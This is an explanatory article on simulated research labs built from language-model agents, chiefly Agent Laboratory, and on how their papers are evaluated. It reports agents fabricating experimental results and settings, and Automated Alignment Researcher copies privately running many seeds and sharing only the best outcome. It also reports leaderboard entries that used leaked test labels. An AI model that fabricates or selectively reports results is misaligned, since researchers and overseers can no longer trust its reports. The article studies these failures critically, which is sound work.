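# Teams of language-model agents that simulate a research lab and run machine-learning experiments from literature review to paper

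## What a simulated research lab is and how its work is judged

A simulated research lab is software in which copies of a language model take the jobs of a university lab (PhD student, postdoc, machine-learning engineer, professor). People supply an idea or a general direction, and the software searches the literature, plans an experiment, writes and runs the code, and writes a paper on the results. The research is usually about machine learning, in which programs learn a task from examples.

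Research groups have built simulated research labs since 2024. These labs divide the work in quite different ways. Producing a paper with one is much easier than determining whether to believe the paper.

### Models, agents and roles

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, write the probability of the next token as $p(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \theta)$, where $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it and $\theta$ stands for the numbers set in training. The model produces prose or computer code by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

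An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it and returns the output as text (such as a list of papers, a training score, or an error message), and the model writes its next command. The loop stops when the model issues a closing command or the budget runs out.

An agent's role is the job it holds. The role includes a role prompt, which is a passage at the start of the model's input that casts it as, say, a professor. It also includes what the agent may do and what earlier work it may read, and these permissions can matter more than the prompt. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes Glia, a system in which two agents, both running on OpenAI's o3, design software for scheduling requests to language models. The Researcher can edit files and run code. The Supervisor has no tools and cannot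 see the code, so it can only read the Researcher's output and reply. Glia's designers wanted the Supervisor to be an independent reviewer rather than a second worker. Two agents that differ only in their role prompts are a weaker sort of team, since they are the same model with the same powers.

Akhbari also reserves the word "agent" for something with a private memory that lasts from one turn to the next. By this definition, a critic that keeps running notes is an agent, but one that starts from nothing at every call is a tool that the other agents use.

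In a hand-off, one agent finishes a plan, a program or a draft, and an agent in another role starts from it. A pipeline is a fixed series of these stages, where each stage's output is the next stage's input. Hand-offs keep each agent's job small, but they also carry mistakes forward, since an engineer agent that receives a bad plan will usually write good code for the wrong experiment.

### What a machine-learning experiment involves

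Lu and colleagues mention, as one starting point, a small language model that trains on the works of Shakespeare in a few minutes. Suppose a lab is testing whether that model learns better when its training steps shrink over time. The lab first checks the literature, because others may already have answered the question. It then plans what to compare and how to measure it, and splits the data into one part for training and another held back for testing. Next, it writes the code and runs each version several times, because training starts from random numbers and two runs of the same version can score differently by chance. Finally, it analyzes whether the gap between the versions is larger than this random variation, and reports all these steps in a paper.

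Every step of machine-learning research can happen on a computer, which is the main reason language-model agents automated this field first. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) give this reason for choosing machine learning in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. Biology had automated discovery much earlier, but it needed machines to handle living material. *Automating the practice of science* describes Adam, a robot scientist that worked out the function of enzymes in yeast, and its successor Eve, which screened compounds for new drugs. In 2024, Lu and colleagues put the cost of producing a complete machine-learning paper with agents at under $15.

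### Where the idea came from

Role-playing agents were first used for tasks other than research. In MetaGPT, for example, agents with different role prompts turn a one-line description of a program into working software by passing structured documents from one agent to the next. The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI and its university partners released in August 2024, took a machine-learning project from idea to paper.

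The Virtual Lab, which worked on biology, imitated an actual lab group more closely. James Zou of Stanford and John Pak of the research institute CZ Biohub San Francisco began working together in the spring of 2024 and published the result in *Nature* in July 2025. According to CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food*, a human user creates a principal-investigator agent, which assembles a team of specialist agents and runs meetings with them. Another agent, the Scientific Critic, asks sceptical questions. The human researchers set the problem and stepped in at key moments, but wrote only about 1% of the words in the conversations.

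The agents built a computational procedure to design nanobodies, small proteins that work like antibodies, against new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. According to *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, the procedure started from four known nanobodies, used a protein language model to evaluate mutations, predicted the resulting structures with AlphaFold-Multimer, refined them with the program Rosetta, and ranked the candidates by a weighted score. The procedure produced 92 designs, which Pak's lab made and tested. Two showed promising binding to recent variants.

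So people did the laboratory work, and the physical test did not depend on anything the agents had written. A paper about a machine-learning experiment gets no such check unless somebody reruns the code. Zou and Pak also told CZ Biohub that agents with different roles did better than one agent working alone. This is the central claim behind simulated labs, and other researchers have since tested it in controlled experiments.

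The field has grown quickly. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*, list 139 public code repositories and 101 papers as of 10 June 2026. The 139 include benchmarks, code libraries and reading lists, so the number of working agents is smaller, and 83 of the entries came from two lists that already existed. The more telling figures concern checking. In 48 of the repositories ordinary code decides whether to accept a result, in 33 a language model decides, 19 combine the two, and 39 have no such mechanism at all. (The scheme had no category for human review.)

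Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin connect Agent Laboratory to 24 papers, more than any other repository. This count is poor evidence of influence because they assigned the connections themselves. When they searched the full text of seven papers, they found a mention of the connected repository for only 3 of 29 connections.

### Three ways to organise the agents

What separates the designs is who decides which agent acts next.

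In a fixed pipeline, the programmer decides the order of the stages before the run begins. MetaGPT works this way, and Agent Laboratory mostly does too. A fixed order is easy to follow and debug, but the agents can return to an earlier stage only if the programmer has written that option into the pipeline.

In a lab with a central coordinator, an agent decides during the run what to do next. The Virtual Lab's principal investigator is one example. *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system. Worker agents run different experiments in parallel, and a panel of principal-investigator agents writes memos on the results. A chair then turns the memos into an agenda for the next round, listing which directions to continue, stop, validate or explore. The work therefore depends on the coordinator's judgement and on how accurately the memos describe experiments that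 the coordinator did not run.

A self-organising team has no fixed schedule or leader. Each agent reads what the others have posted and chooses its own next step. The Automated Alignment Researcher, another of Akhbari's cases, comes close to this form. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work in parallel and communicate through a shared forum, although each starts from an assigned research direction. All nine have the same role, so a team of agents does not need to be divided into professor and student, and any benefit of having many agents must be distinguished from any benefit of giving them different roles.

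### Four meanings of "reliable"

People who call one of these systems reliable, or unreliable, may mean any of four things:

1. The run finishes, and a paper or a program comes out at the end.
2. The paper reports what the code did.
3. The experiment supports the claim.
4. The finding is new and worth having.

In the Shakespeare experiment, an agent could meet some of these standards and fail others. It might complete the run and print a table of five training runs when the code performed only one. The other four results are fabricated, and many researchers call them hallucinations. Or the agent might honestly report one run of each version and conclude that shrinking steps are better, when the difference could be luck. Or it might do ten careful runs of each version and confirm a result that has been in textbooks for years.

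All of these failures happen. Akhbari cites MLR-Bench, a test of research agents, whose auditors found fabricated or invalid results in 8 of 10 coding-agent tasks. Copies of the Automated Alignment Researcher privately ran a method from many random starting points and shared only the best outcome, so the numbers they reported were true but did not support the conclusion. Lu and colleagues (2026) list naive ideas, wrong implementations of the main idea and inaccurate citations among the common faults of The AI Scientist.

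### Conference scores

Most evaluations of simulated labs use the review form of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. NeurIPS's *2024 Reviewer Guidelines* define the overall score as follows.

| Score | Verdict | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Award quality | Flawless, groundbreaking for one or more areas of AI |
| 9 | Very strong accept | Flawless, groundbreaking for at least one area |
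| 8 | Strong accept | Technically strong, novel, excellent impact on at least one area |
| 7 | Accept | Solid, high impact on at least one sub-area |
| 6 | Weak accept | Solid, moderate to high impact, no major concerns |
| 5 | Borderline accept | Solid, reasons to accept outweigh reasons to reject |
| 4 | Borderline reject | Solid, reasons to reject outweigh reasons to accept |
| 3 | Reject | Technical flaws or weak evaluation, for instance |
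| 2 | Strong reject | Major flaws or poor evaluation, for instance |
| 1 | Very strong reject | Trivial results, for instance |

Reviewers also grade soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) later cut the overall scale to 1 to 6 and replaced the three sub-scores with quality, clarity, significance and originality. Readers need to know a score's year to interpret it, because a 5 is a borderline accept on the old scale and a clear accept on the new one.

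The form covers soundness and the value of the contribution, the third and fourth meanings of "reliable". It is a much weaker check on whether the paper reports what the code did. NeurIPS does not require reviewers to read the supplementary material or run the code. When the authors are human, reviewers can mostly trust that the experiments took place.

### The LLM reviewer

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model fill in the form. In the 2024 version by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o receives the raw text of the paper and returns scores, strengths, weaknesses and a decision. In the best set-up, the model gets one sample review as a guide and generates five reviews, with rounds of self-criticism. It then acts as the area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the reviews.

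The developers compared the LLM reviewer's decisions with the real ones for 500 papers submitted to another major conference, ICLR, in 2022. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so a coin toss scores 50%. The LLM reviewer scored 65%. Human reviewers scored 66% in an experiment in which NeurIPS had two sets of reviewers judge the same papers, which is only 16 points better than a coin toss. The LLM reviewer accepted 31% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the humans. Results also depended heavily on the choice of model. Without an adjusted cut-off, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 95% of the rejected papers, while GPT-4o-mini rejected 94% of the accepted ones.

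The newer reviewer that Lu and colleagues describe in 2026 has a balanced accuracy of 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which its model could not have been trained on. It is also more lenient and accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that ICLR had rejected, so a favourable review from it is weak evidence that a paper is good.

These comparisons all used papers written by people. An LLM reviewer that works from the text alone cannot check whether a table came from an experimental run, and invented results can look as tidy as real ones. Not every developer makes the comparison, either. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin found that the code for the first AI Scientist included the 500-paper test but the code for its successor did not.

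### Coding contests

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, with public rankings and medals. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 past Kaggle competitions into a test for agents. An agent gets the task description, the data and normally 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. It must submit predictions for test examples whose answers it has not received. Grading software scores the predictions and works out where that score would have placed among the original human competitors. The top 10% earn at least a bronze medal in contests with a thousand teams or more, as do the top 40% in contests with fewer than 250 teams. The main measure is the percentage of attempts that win any medal.

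The agent does not compute its own score here, so it cannot invent one. The first results also show that an agent can finish most of its runs but do well in few of them. OpenAI's o1-preview, inside a program called AIDE that repeatedly revises candidate solutions, made a submission in 98.4% of attempts. The submission was valid in 82.8% of attempts, beat the median human team in 29.4% and won a medal in 16.9%.

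Those figures, from October 2024, are long out of date. By April 2026 the best score on the leaderboard of OpenAI's *MLE-bench*, among entries not known to have used leaked answers, was 61.3%, from a system using Gemini 3 Pro. In August *ScienceFlow* (2026), a Huawei system using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 70.2%. The same month Li and colleagues reported 80.0% for Praxist and 73.3% for Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on Claude Opus 4.8. In November *Pro² Agent* (2026), which has principal-investigator, implementation and reviewer agents, won medals in 76.0% of the competitions, with 48 hours for each.

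Small gaps between such numbers deserve little weight. The top entry on the April leaderboard, at 77.8%, is flagged for using leaked test labels, and OpenAI lists several competitions whose data files reveal the answers. Medals are also a crude measure. *MLE-World* (2026) cites a contest to recognise cactuses in aerial photographs in which 150 teams share a perfect score, so an agent scoring 0.99996 out of 1 wins no medal. In the paper's experiments, one system won gold twice as often as another but produced fewer valid submissions and ranked lower on average.

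MLE-bench also doesn't test most of what a lab does. Kaggle has already chosen the question and the measure of success, and the agent doesn't have to write a paper. *FML-bench* (2025) argues that the tasks reward managing data and formatting submissions, which may draw attention away from understanding machine learning. A high medal rate is good evidence that an agent can do the engineer's job, but very little evidence that it can do the professor's.

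## Agent Laboratory: who does what, from literature review to report

Agent Laboratory copies the staff of a university lab more literally than most research systems do, with agents that act as a PhD student, a postdoc, a professor and two engineers. Schmidgall, Su and colleagues at the chip company AMD, Johns Hopkins University and ETH Zurich first described it in *Agent Laboratory* in January 2025. They published a revised version that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

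The user gives Agent Laboratory a research idea and, optionally, notes such as which dataset to use or how much computing power the agents have. The agents return a report and the code behind it. This is a narrower job than that of The AI Scientist, which also invents the ideas. Schmidgall and colleagues, who call the user "the pilot" on the project's website, intend the report as an account of what the agents did rather than a finished paper. The user can then scale up the experiment and write their own paper.

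The design is unusually easy to inspect because the paper's appendix includes the prompts and Schmidgall's *Agent Laboratory* repository contains the code. This code dates from March 2025 or later, so it may not match what the team ran for the January paper, and it differs from the paper in several important places.

### One question, seven stages

One of the developers' five test questions was whether image transformers are more or less sensitive to pixel noise than convolutional networks. Both types of program recognise what is in a picture. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so its early layers respond to a few neighbouring pixels at a time. An image transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them at once. Pixel noise is random change in the brightness or colour of individual pixels, like the grain in a photograph taken in the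 dark. A researcher could answer the question by adding more and more noise to a set of test images and comparing how quickly accuracy falls for one network of each type.

Agent Laboratory takes such a question through seven stages.

| Stage | Roles | Commands | Hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review | PhD student | Search arXiv, fetch a full paper, add a paper | Summaries of the chosen papers |
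| Plan formulation | PhD student, postdoc | Both talk; the postdoc submits | A plan |
| Data preparation | ML engineer, software engineer | The ML engineer runs code and searches for datasets; the software engineer submits | Code that loads the data |
| Running experiments | ML engineer, using mle-solver | Rewrite or edit the program | Experiment code and its printed output |
| Results interpretation | PhD student, postdoc | Both talk; the postdoc submits | A written interpretation |
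| Report writing | PhD student, professor, using paper-solver | Rewrite or edit the text | A report |
| Report refinement | Three LLM reviewers, PhD student | Score the report; finish or go back | A finished project or a new round |

On every turn outside the two solvers, the program assembles a prompt from the agent's job title, its instructions for the stage, the commands it may use, the earlier work it may read, and a record of its recent turns. The prompt ends with a request for a single command. Once a stage has used 70% of its allotted steps, the program adds an instruction to finish and submit as soon as possible.

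### Reading the literature

The PhD agent does the literature review alone. With the SUMMARY command, it sends a search query to arXiv, an online archive of research papers, and gets back abstracts. (The number of abstracts is 20 in the main text of the Agent Laboratory paper, but five in its settings list and in the code.) FULL_TEXT fetches a whole paper, which takes up so much of the prompt that the program deletes it after a few turns. ADD_PAPER adds a paper to the review, along with a summary the agent writes.

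For the noise question, the agent might search for "vision transformer robustness", open two or three of the results and add those that compare the two types of network. The stage ends when the review contains the required number of papers (five by default).

The planners and engineers receive a list of paper numbers and summaries but never see the papers. If the PhD agent misreads a result, or writes its summary from an abstract, no later agent can notice by checking the original.

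### Agreeing on a plan

The PhD agent and the postdoc agent then discuss what experiment to run. Both read the same literature review and have instructions to aim for a very simple experiment. The plan must specify the models, the type of dataset and the exact procedure. Both agents can message each other with the DIALOGUE command. Only the postdoc has a second command, PLAN, which submits the plan and ends the stage.

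A good plan for the noise question might name two small pretrained networks, a public dataset of labelled photographs, five noise levels, and several repetitions at each level. Neither agent's instructions mention repetitions, so unless an agent proposes them unprompted, the results may not show whether a difference between the networks is real or due to chance.

In the version in Schmidgall's repository, both agents' prompts also call for an idea that is "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". This is strange when the user has already chosen the question, and it is in tension with the request for a simple experiment. If the postdoc never submits a plan, this version by default records the plan as "No plan specified." and moves on to data preparation, so a run may produce a report without a plan.

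### Preparing the data

The machine-learning engineer writes Python code, and the program runs it and returns the output, including any error messages. This agent can also search Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing website. The software engineer reads the other engineer's code and output, comments on them, and submits the final version with SUBMIT_CODE. The program runs the submission before accepting it and sends it back if it fails.

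The code must load a dataset from Hugging Face, so the engineers cannot get through the stage by making up a few rows of data. However, the code can run successfully even if they chose an unsuitable dataset. For example, code that loads blurry thumbnails would pass, even though researchers may learn little from them about noise in ordinary photographs.

The program pastes the finished loading code at the top of every experiment that follows, so any mistake in it affects all of them.

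### mle-solver: writing and running the experiment

The ML engineer does not hold a conversation in the next stage. Instead, mle-solver runs a search. It writes a program, tries changes to it and keeps the versions that score best. In outline, Schmidgall and colleagues describe this procedure:

```
write a first program from the plan and the literature review
pool = [first program]

repeat for a fixed number of steps:
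    pick a program at random from the pool
    make several changed versions of it, each by
        EDIT    (replace a range of lines) or
        REPLACE (write a whole new file)
    for each version:
        run it
        if it fails, repair it and run it again (up to 3 repairs)
        if it works, a language model scores it from 0 to 1
        write a reflection: how to fix the error, or raise the score
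    if the best version beats the worst program in the pool,
        swap them

return the top program and its printed output
```

Choosing at random from a pool adds variety. A search that always continued from the single best program could get stuck improving a poor approach. Making several versions at each step also protects the search from one bad edit.

The searches in the paper were tiny. The settings list gives three solver steps, a pool of at most two programs, two versions per step and ten minutes per experiment. Both the list and the code allow two repair attempts, not three. The team ran everything on a 2023 MacBook Pro. For the noise question, these limits practically rule out training a large image transformer from scratch, so the agents would have to use small or pretrained networks.

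The score is the most important part of the procedure because it determines which experiment the lab reports. The same backend model that wrote the program also scores it, using the plan, the code and the printed output. For scoring, the model is prompted to act as a professor and rate how well the programmer followed the plan, built the code and "got the proper output".

Schmidgall and colleagues compare this with AIDE, the program behind the early MLE-bench results, which scores each solution by its accuracy. This works because a Kaggle contest sets a measurable goal, which the noise question lacks. If the transformer loses 30 points of accuracy and the convolutional network loses 20, neither number makes the experiment good or bad. A scorer that compares the code with the plan has the advantage of handling almost any research question.

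However, nobody measures whether the experiment is right. Suppose one program adds noise correctly and shows no difference between the networks, while another mistakenly adds noise to only one network's images and shows a large difference. The scorer can catch the mistake only by reading the code closely. Otherwise, the second program may well look like the one with the proper output. The main safeguard against broken measurements is a prompt instruction that the method must not get 0% accuracy, since that would mean something has gone wrong.

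Schmidgall's code simplifies the search further. Its pool holds only one program, so the random choice has no effect. The reflection step also serves little purpose now. The code requests a reflection only when a new program is about to enter the pool. By then it has removed the old program but not yet added the new one, so the request contains no code to reflect on. The solver can still learn from its mistakes, because its prompt includes a record of the last two attempts and their output.

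### Interpreting the results

The PhD and postdoc agents then discuss what the output means. Both receive the literature review, the plan, all the code and the printed results. They talk using DIALOGUE as before, and the postdoc ends the stage by submitting an INTERPRETATION.

The instructions require the agents to report numbers and measures of significance accurately, and also to find "an exciting interpretation that could make a compelling paper". These demands can conflict, for example if the two networks respond to noise in the same way, because an accurate interpretation is then unlikely to be exciting.

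Neither agent can run code at this stage. If mle-solver tested each network only once, the agents cannot order more runs to measure how much the results vary. They can either admit that the evidence is thin or make a claim about statistical significance that no calculation supports. A human researcher would go back and run more experiments, but the pipeline has already passed the experiment stage.

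### paper-solver: writing the report

The paper has the PhD and professor agents write the report together, using paper-solver. This module also makes changes and keeps what scores best, but it works on a document in LaTeX, a typesetting language that must compile before it produces a readable page. Combining the description by Schmidgall and colleagues with the details in the code gives five steps:

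1. The solver writes an empty document with eight headings: abstract, introduction, background, related work, methods, experimental setup, results and discussion. Each has a placeholder under it.
2. For most sections, it searches arXiv for papers to cite. It gives up after about five failed queries.
3. It fills in the placeholders one at a time. The program compiles the document after each section, and if this fails, the solver tries again with the error message in front of it.
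4. It improves the full draft by replacing ranges of lines. An edit that does not compile has no effect.
5. An LLM reviewer fills in the NeurIPS form for the edited version, and the solver keeps that version if it beats the best so far. Steps 4 and 5 repeat, five times in the paper's settings.

The reviewer's prompt comes from The AI Scientist. Schmidgall's code turns the completed form into a single number:

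$$S = 10 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i \, (r_i / m_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rating on one item of the form, $m_i$ is the highest possible rating and $w_i$ is the item's weight. The overall rating has a weight of 1.0, contribution 0.4 and presentation 0.2. Soundness, quality, clarity, originality, significance and the reviewer's confidence each have a weight of 0.1.

These weights favor presentation over soundness. Raising presentation from 2 to 4 adds 0.45 points to $S$, while the same improvement in soundness adds only 0.23. The imbalance is smaller than it looks from these figures, because the overall rating makes up almost half the total and should partly reflect soundness. The weight on confidence is odd, because a reviewer who is certain that a paper is bad gives it a slightly higher score than one who is unsure.

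A bigger problem is that the reviewer receives only the plan and the report's text, not the experiment code or its output, so it could not spot a table row for a noise level that no program tested.

The solver's prompt includes the code and output, along with instructions that the numbers must match and that it must not hallucinate results. The paper must also be about 4,000 words long, and the program keeps telling the solver how many words are still missing. A ten-minute experiment on a laptop may not supply enough material for that length, so a model trying to reach it could easily invent details. In one report on this question, gpt-4o made up a whole set of training settings.

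The solver may also work from less of the literature than its citations suggest. The code truncates the solver's copy of the literature review to 20,000 characters. Before the cut, that copy includes the full text of each paper, so the first paper alone can fill the space.

### Reviewing the report and going back

Three LLM reviewers then score the finished report using the same form. The code gives each a one-sentence persona. The first is told to expect good experiments that lead to insights, the second to look for an idea with impact in the field, and the third to look for novelty. The code describes the first two as "harsh but fair", or close to it, and the third as harsh but also open-minded.

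The PhD agent reads the reviews and decides whether the project is finished or needs more work, so the workflow can loop back to an earlier stage. According to the paper, the agent can return to planning, experimentation or interpretation, but the code allows only a return to planning. In the second round, the agents keep the literature review and also receive the old code, results, interpretation, report and reviews.

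By default, however, a setting makes the code skip the PhD agent's decision and treat the project as complete, regardless of the reviews. A user who wants more rounds has to change the number of rounds in the code, and the lab then does that many without using the reviews to decide when to stop.

Even with the override off, the PhD agent could not check the report for fabricated results, because its prompt at this stage includes the code, the output and the reviews, but not the report. In a first round, only paper-solver has both the report and the experiment's output at the same time, and the reviewer that scores its work does not receive the output.

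### Autonomous and co-pilot mode

In autonomous mode, the stages run in sequence without human intervention. Schmidgall and colleagues say people contribute only the initial idea, but the notes can add a lot to it. The repository's sample notes, for a different project on mathematics problems, specify which model to use, require the agents to evaluate all 500 test questions, and include the code for loading the data. A result from an autonomous run is hard to judge without knowing how much of the plan was already in the notes.

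In co-pilot mode, the program stops after each stage and shows the result to a user, who can accept it or give the agents notes and have them repeat the stage. For example, a user studying the noise question might read the plan, see that it tests one kind of noise, and ask for two more.

This gives people less control than the name suggests. In Schmidgall's code, the checkpoint is a yes-or-no question followed by a box for notes, so the user cannot edit the plan directly. Rejecting a plan also erases the agents' memory of the stage, and the program does not save the rejected version. The agents start again with the note but without the old plan, so the note has to restate whatever should stay. "Keep everything, but add blur" would therefore be a poor note.

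Two other faults in this version affect the stages where human judgement matters most. After the experiments, the program shows the user the code and invites comments, but files them under data preparation. When mle-solver runs again, it reads only the notes filed under running experiments, so it misses these comments. At the end, the program prompts the user to finish or go back, but discards the answer. These may be recent bugs that participants in the paper's study never encountered. Users of this version should still put instructions about the experiment in the notes before the run begins.

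Co-pilot mode adds one check that autonomous mode lacks. The program saves the experiment's output to a file, so a person at the report-writing checkpoint can compare it with the tables in the report.

### What a role consists of

Each agent's identity comes from a short role prompt. In the appendix, Schmidgall and colleagues give the PhD agent's prompt as "You are a computer science PhD student at a top university." The professor's is "You are a computer science professor at a top university." The postdoc's has the same form, and the ML engineer also "works" at a top university. None of these prompts describes a specialism, a research style or a set of standards, so those have to come from whatever the model associates with a word like "professor."

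The roles otherwise differ only in the stage instructions, the commands and the earlier work in their prompts. In Schmidgall's code, all five staff agents are variants of one basic agent, and each variant fills in the same template.

The postdoc and PhD student agents differ little when they plan. They receive the same literature review and almost the same instructions, except that the postdoc is "directing" and the student is "being directed". The postdoc has no extra knowledge to draw on. In practice, its seniority consists of deciding when the conversation ends, because it holds the PLAN command. Glia's Supervisor, by contrast, cannot see the code, so it at least has a different view of the work from the Researcher's.

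Job titles are also interchangeable. In the paper's main text, a software engineer supervises data preparation, but in the appendix the PhD student does. In the code, the software engineer's instructions match the PhD student's word for word except for the title. The ML engineer's prompt still refers to a PhD student as its director.

The professor's job differs even more between the paper and the code. The paper describes the professor as a co-author of the report. In the code, the conversation between the professor and the PhD student is disabled. Paper-solver writes the report under a PhD student's role prompt, and the professor writes only the README file for the code. The prompt that scores experiments for mle-solver also uses the title "professor", but that scorer is a separate call to the model and shares nothing with the professor agent.

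At the end of each successful stage, the program copies the result to all five staff agents and erases their conversation histories, so the agents do not build up experience in their roles either. The PhD student agent that interprets the results has the plan but no record of the discussion that led to it. Akhbari's definition of an agent requires a private memory that lasts between turns. By that definition, the PhD student is an agent within a stage but hardly the same agent from one stage to the next. The reviewers and the scorer start afresh at every call, so Akhbari would class them as tools.

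Some of the divisions are more substantial because they limit what an agent can find out. The ML engineer can run code during data preparation, but the agents that interpret the results cannot. The reviewers judge the report without seeing the experiment. These restrictions matter more for the reliability of the report than the difference between a postdoc and a professor. Using a different model in each role might also bring different strengths and blind spots. The code lets users choose a model for each stage, but two agents that talk to each other in a stage always run on the same one.

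Schmidgall and colleagues did not test whether the roles help. They compared three backend models, compared autonomous with co-pilot mode, and tried mle-solver alone on Kaggle contests, but they report no run in which they removed a role, merged two, or took out the role prompts. One easy test would be to remove the postdoc agent, give the PhD agent the PLAN command, and have people compare plans from the two set-ups without knowing which produced them. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the conversation between the PhD and postdoc agents improves the plan or just makes it take longer.

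## Agent Laboratory: what its authors measured

Schmidgall and colleagues measured how good the lab's papers were, whether human guidance improved them, what each stage cost, how often it failed, and how well mle-solver did in Kaggle contests. The lab ran on OpenAI's gpt-4o and two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, which work through a problem at length before answering. All three models date from 2024, and those of late 2026 are far more capable, so the scores show what this design could do then.

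### Fifteen papers and ten readers

For the first experiment, the lab worked in autonomous mode on five questions, once with each model, and so wrote 15 papers. One question was the one about pixel noise. The other four were about language models:

- Do they show human biases such as anchoring, which means leaning too heavily on the first number mentioned?
- Do they do better on medical exam questions when told to weigh several possible diagnoses?
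- Does word order affect their answers in multiple-choice tests?
- Does playing a gendered role change their accuracy in mathematics?

An agent can test these four by prompting an existing model, without training anything, which suits a lab with a laptop and ten minutes per experiment.

Ten volunteer PhD students each read three randomly assigned papers, which gave about two readings per paper and ten per model. The students rated the experiments, the writing and the tool's usefulness from 1 to 5, then scored each paper as NeurIPS reviewers would. The LLM reviewer also scored the papers on the NeurIPS criteria.

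| Backend model | Experiments (of 5) | Writing (of 5) | Usefulness (of 5) | Overall, people (of 10) | Overall, LLM reviewer (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| o1-mini | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| o1-preview | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 5.9 |

The students' overall scores averaged 3.8, slightly below a borderline reject. Accepted papers at NeurIPS 2024 averaged about 5.9.

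Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that o1-preview produced the best research, but the evidence is weak. The students preferred o1-mini's experiments, and a half-point difference between models doesn't mean much with ten readings per model. The ratings also vary by question. On pixel noise, the experiments scored 1.5 with gpt-4o and 4.0 with o1-mini. On the medical question, they scored 3.0 with gpt-4o and 2.5 with o1-mini. Since each model wrote only one paper per question, o1-mini may be better at studying noise or may just have had one good run.

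The usefulness ratings look surprisingly high next to the others, probably in large part because of the survey's wording. Readers were told to consider whether they could build on the report, rather than compare it with what a person would do. They then rated the usefulness of a tool that can write such a report, so a reader who thought the experiment was poor could still rate the tool highly.

The survey also stated that the assistant had executed its code and collected data. It linked only to the report, so readers could spot an invented number only if it looked wrong. Their scores are decent evidence about the reports' soundness and value, but weak evidence about whether the reports accurately describe what the code did.

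### The LLM reviewer's extra 2.3 points

The LLM reviewer gave the same papers an average score of 6.1, which is 2.3 points above the students' average and slightly above the average for accepted papers. It scored them higher than the students did on every item of the form, including clarity (3.6 versus 2.4) and soundness (2.9 versus 1.9), both rated on four-point scales.

For example, one of its reviews gives an o1-mini paper on word order a score of 7 and recommends accepting it. The first strength the review lists is "Comprehensive experimental design and methodology." The students who read the paper o1-mini wrote autonomously on this question rated its experiments 2.5 out of 5.

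Subtracting 2.3 points from the LLM reviewer's scores would correct for its leniency, but not for its ranking of the models. People ranked o1-preview first and gpt-4o last, and the LLM reviewer ranked the three models in the reverse order. Its scores for them are only 0.3 points apart, so the reversal could be chance. Still, these results give no evidence that the LLM reviewer can tell better papers from worse ones.

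This is a bigger problem for Agent Laboratory than for a developer who only wants a quick grade, because paper-solver uses the same kind of reviewer to decide which draft to keep. The reviewer's score for a draft can be written as

$$s = q + e$$

where $q$ is the draft's real quality and $e$ is the reviewer's error. Suppose an honest draft on pixel noise admits that the difference between the networks could be luck. It deserves a 4, and the reviewer gives it a 5. A second draft announces a clear winner on the same evidence. It deserves a 3, but the reviewer misses the flaw and gives it a 6. The solver keeps the second draft. An error of the same size for every draft would do no harm, because it would not change which draft wins. The harm comes from errors that favour certain kinds of paper, such as confident ones.

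In the design that the paper describes, such high scores would also give the PhD agent little reason to order another experiment.

It isn't clear how much of the 2.3 points comes from this selection. Paper-solver made only five rounds of edits, which limits how far it could tailor a paper to the LLM reviewer. The reviewer may also overrate any machine-written paper, since such papers tend to be tidy and complete. To separate these explanations, Schmidgall and colleagues could have had both people and the LLM reviewer score the first drafts as well as the final ones. If selection were the cause, the gap between human and LLM scores would be larger for the final drafts.

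Either way, the result limits what developers can conclude from the LLM reviewer's near-human score in the test by Lu and colleagues, which used only papers written by people. Schmidgall and colleagues mention another reason for caution. Their reports got higher automated scores than those of The AI Scientist, although they found their own reports less satisfying and the figures worse.

### Does a human co-pilot help?

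In the second experiment, researchers used the lab in co-pilot mode. Each was to produce one paper on a topic of their own and one on a question from the set of five. The lab ran on o1-mini for every stage except the literature review. The researchers rated the tool and their own papers, and outside researchers then scored those papers.

Schmidgall and colleagues report the number of participants only in the appendix of the November 2025 version. There were ten reviewers and eight co-pilots, all with at least one published paper. The co-pilots received co-authorship as compensation. The paper has ten authors, so if all eight accepted, most of the authors were also test users. This is a reason to discount the co-pilots' ratings of the tool, but not the scores from outside evaluators.

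The co-pilot averages may come from even fewer people than this. All 42 averages for a single type of topic are exact multiples of 0.25, as the average of four ratings always is. With eight ratings, about half the averages should be an odd number of eighths, such as 3.375. Perhaps four people worked on each type of topic, or only four people's ratings went into the table.

The outside researchers gave the co-pilot papers an average overall score of 4.38 and the autonomous papers 3.8. Schmidgall and colleagues report gains of 0.75 in quality and 0.48 in soundness, and almost no change in significance (−0.05) or contribution (+0.03). However, their baseline averages the autonomous papers from all three models, while the co-pilot papers used o1-mini, so o1-mini's autonomous papers would be a fairer comparison.

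| Score | Autonomous, o1-mini | Co-pilot, set questions | Co-pilot, own topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (of 4) | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Soundness (of 4) | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Clarity (of 4) | 2.1 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| Presentation (of 4) | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.75 |
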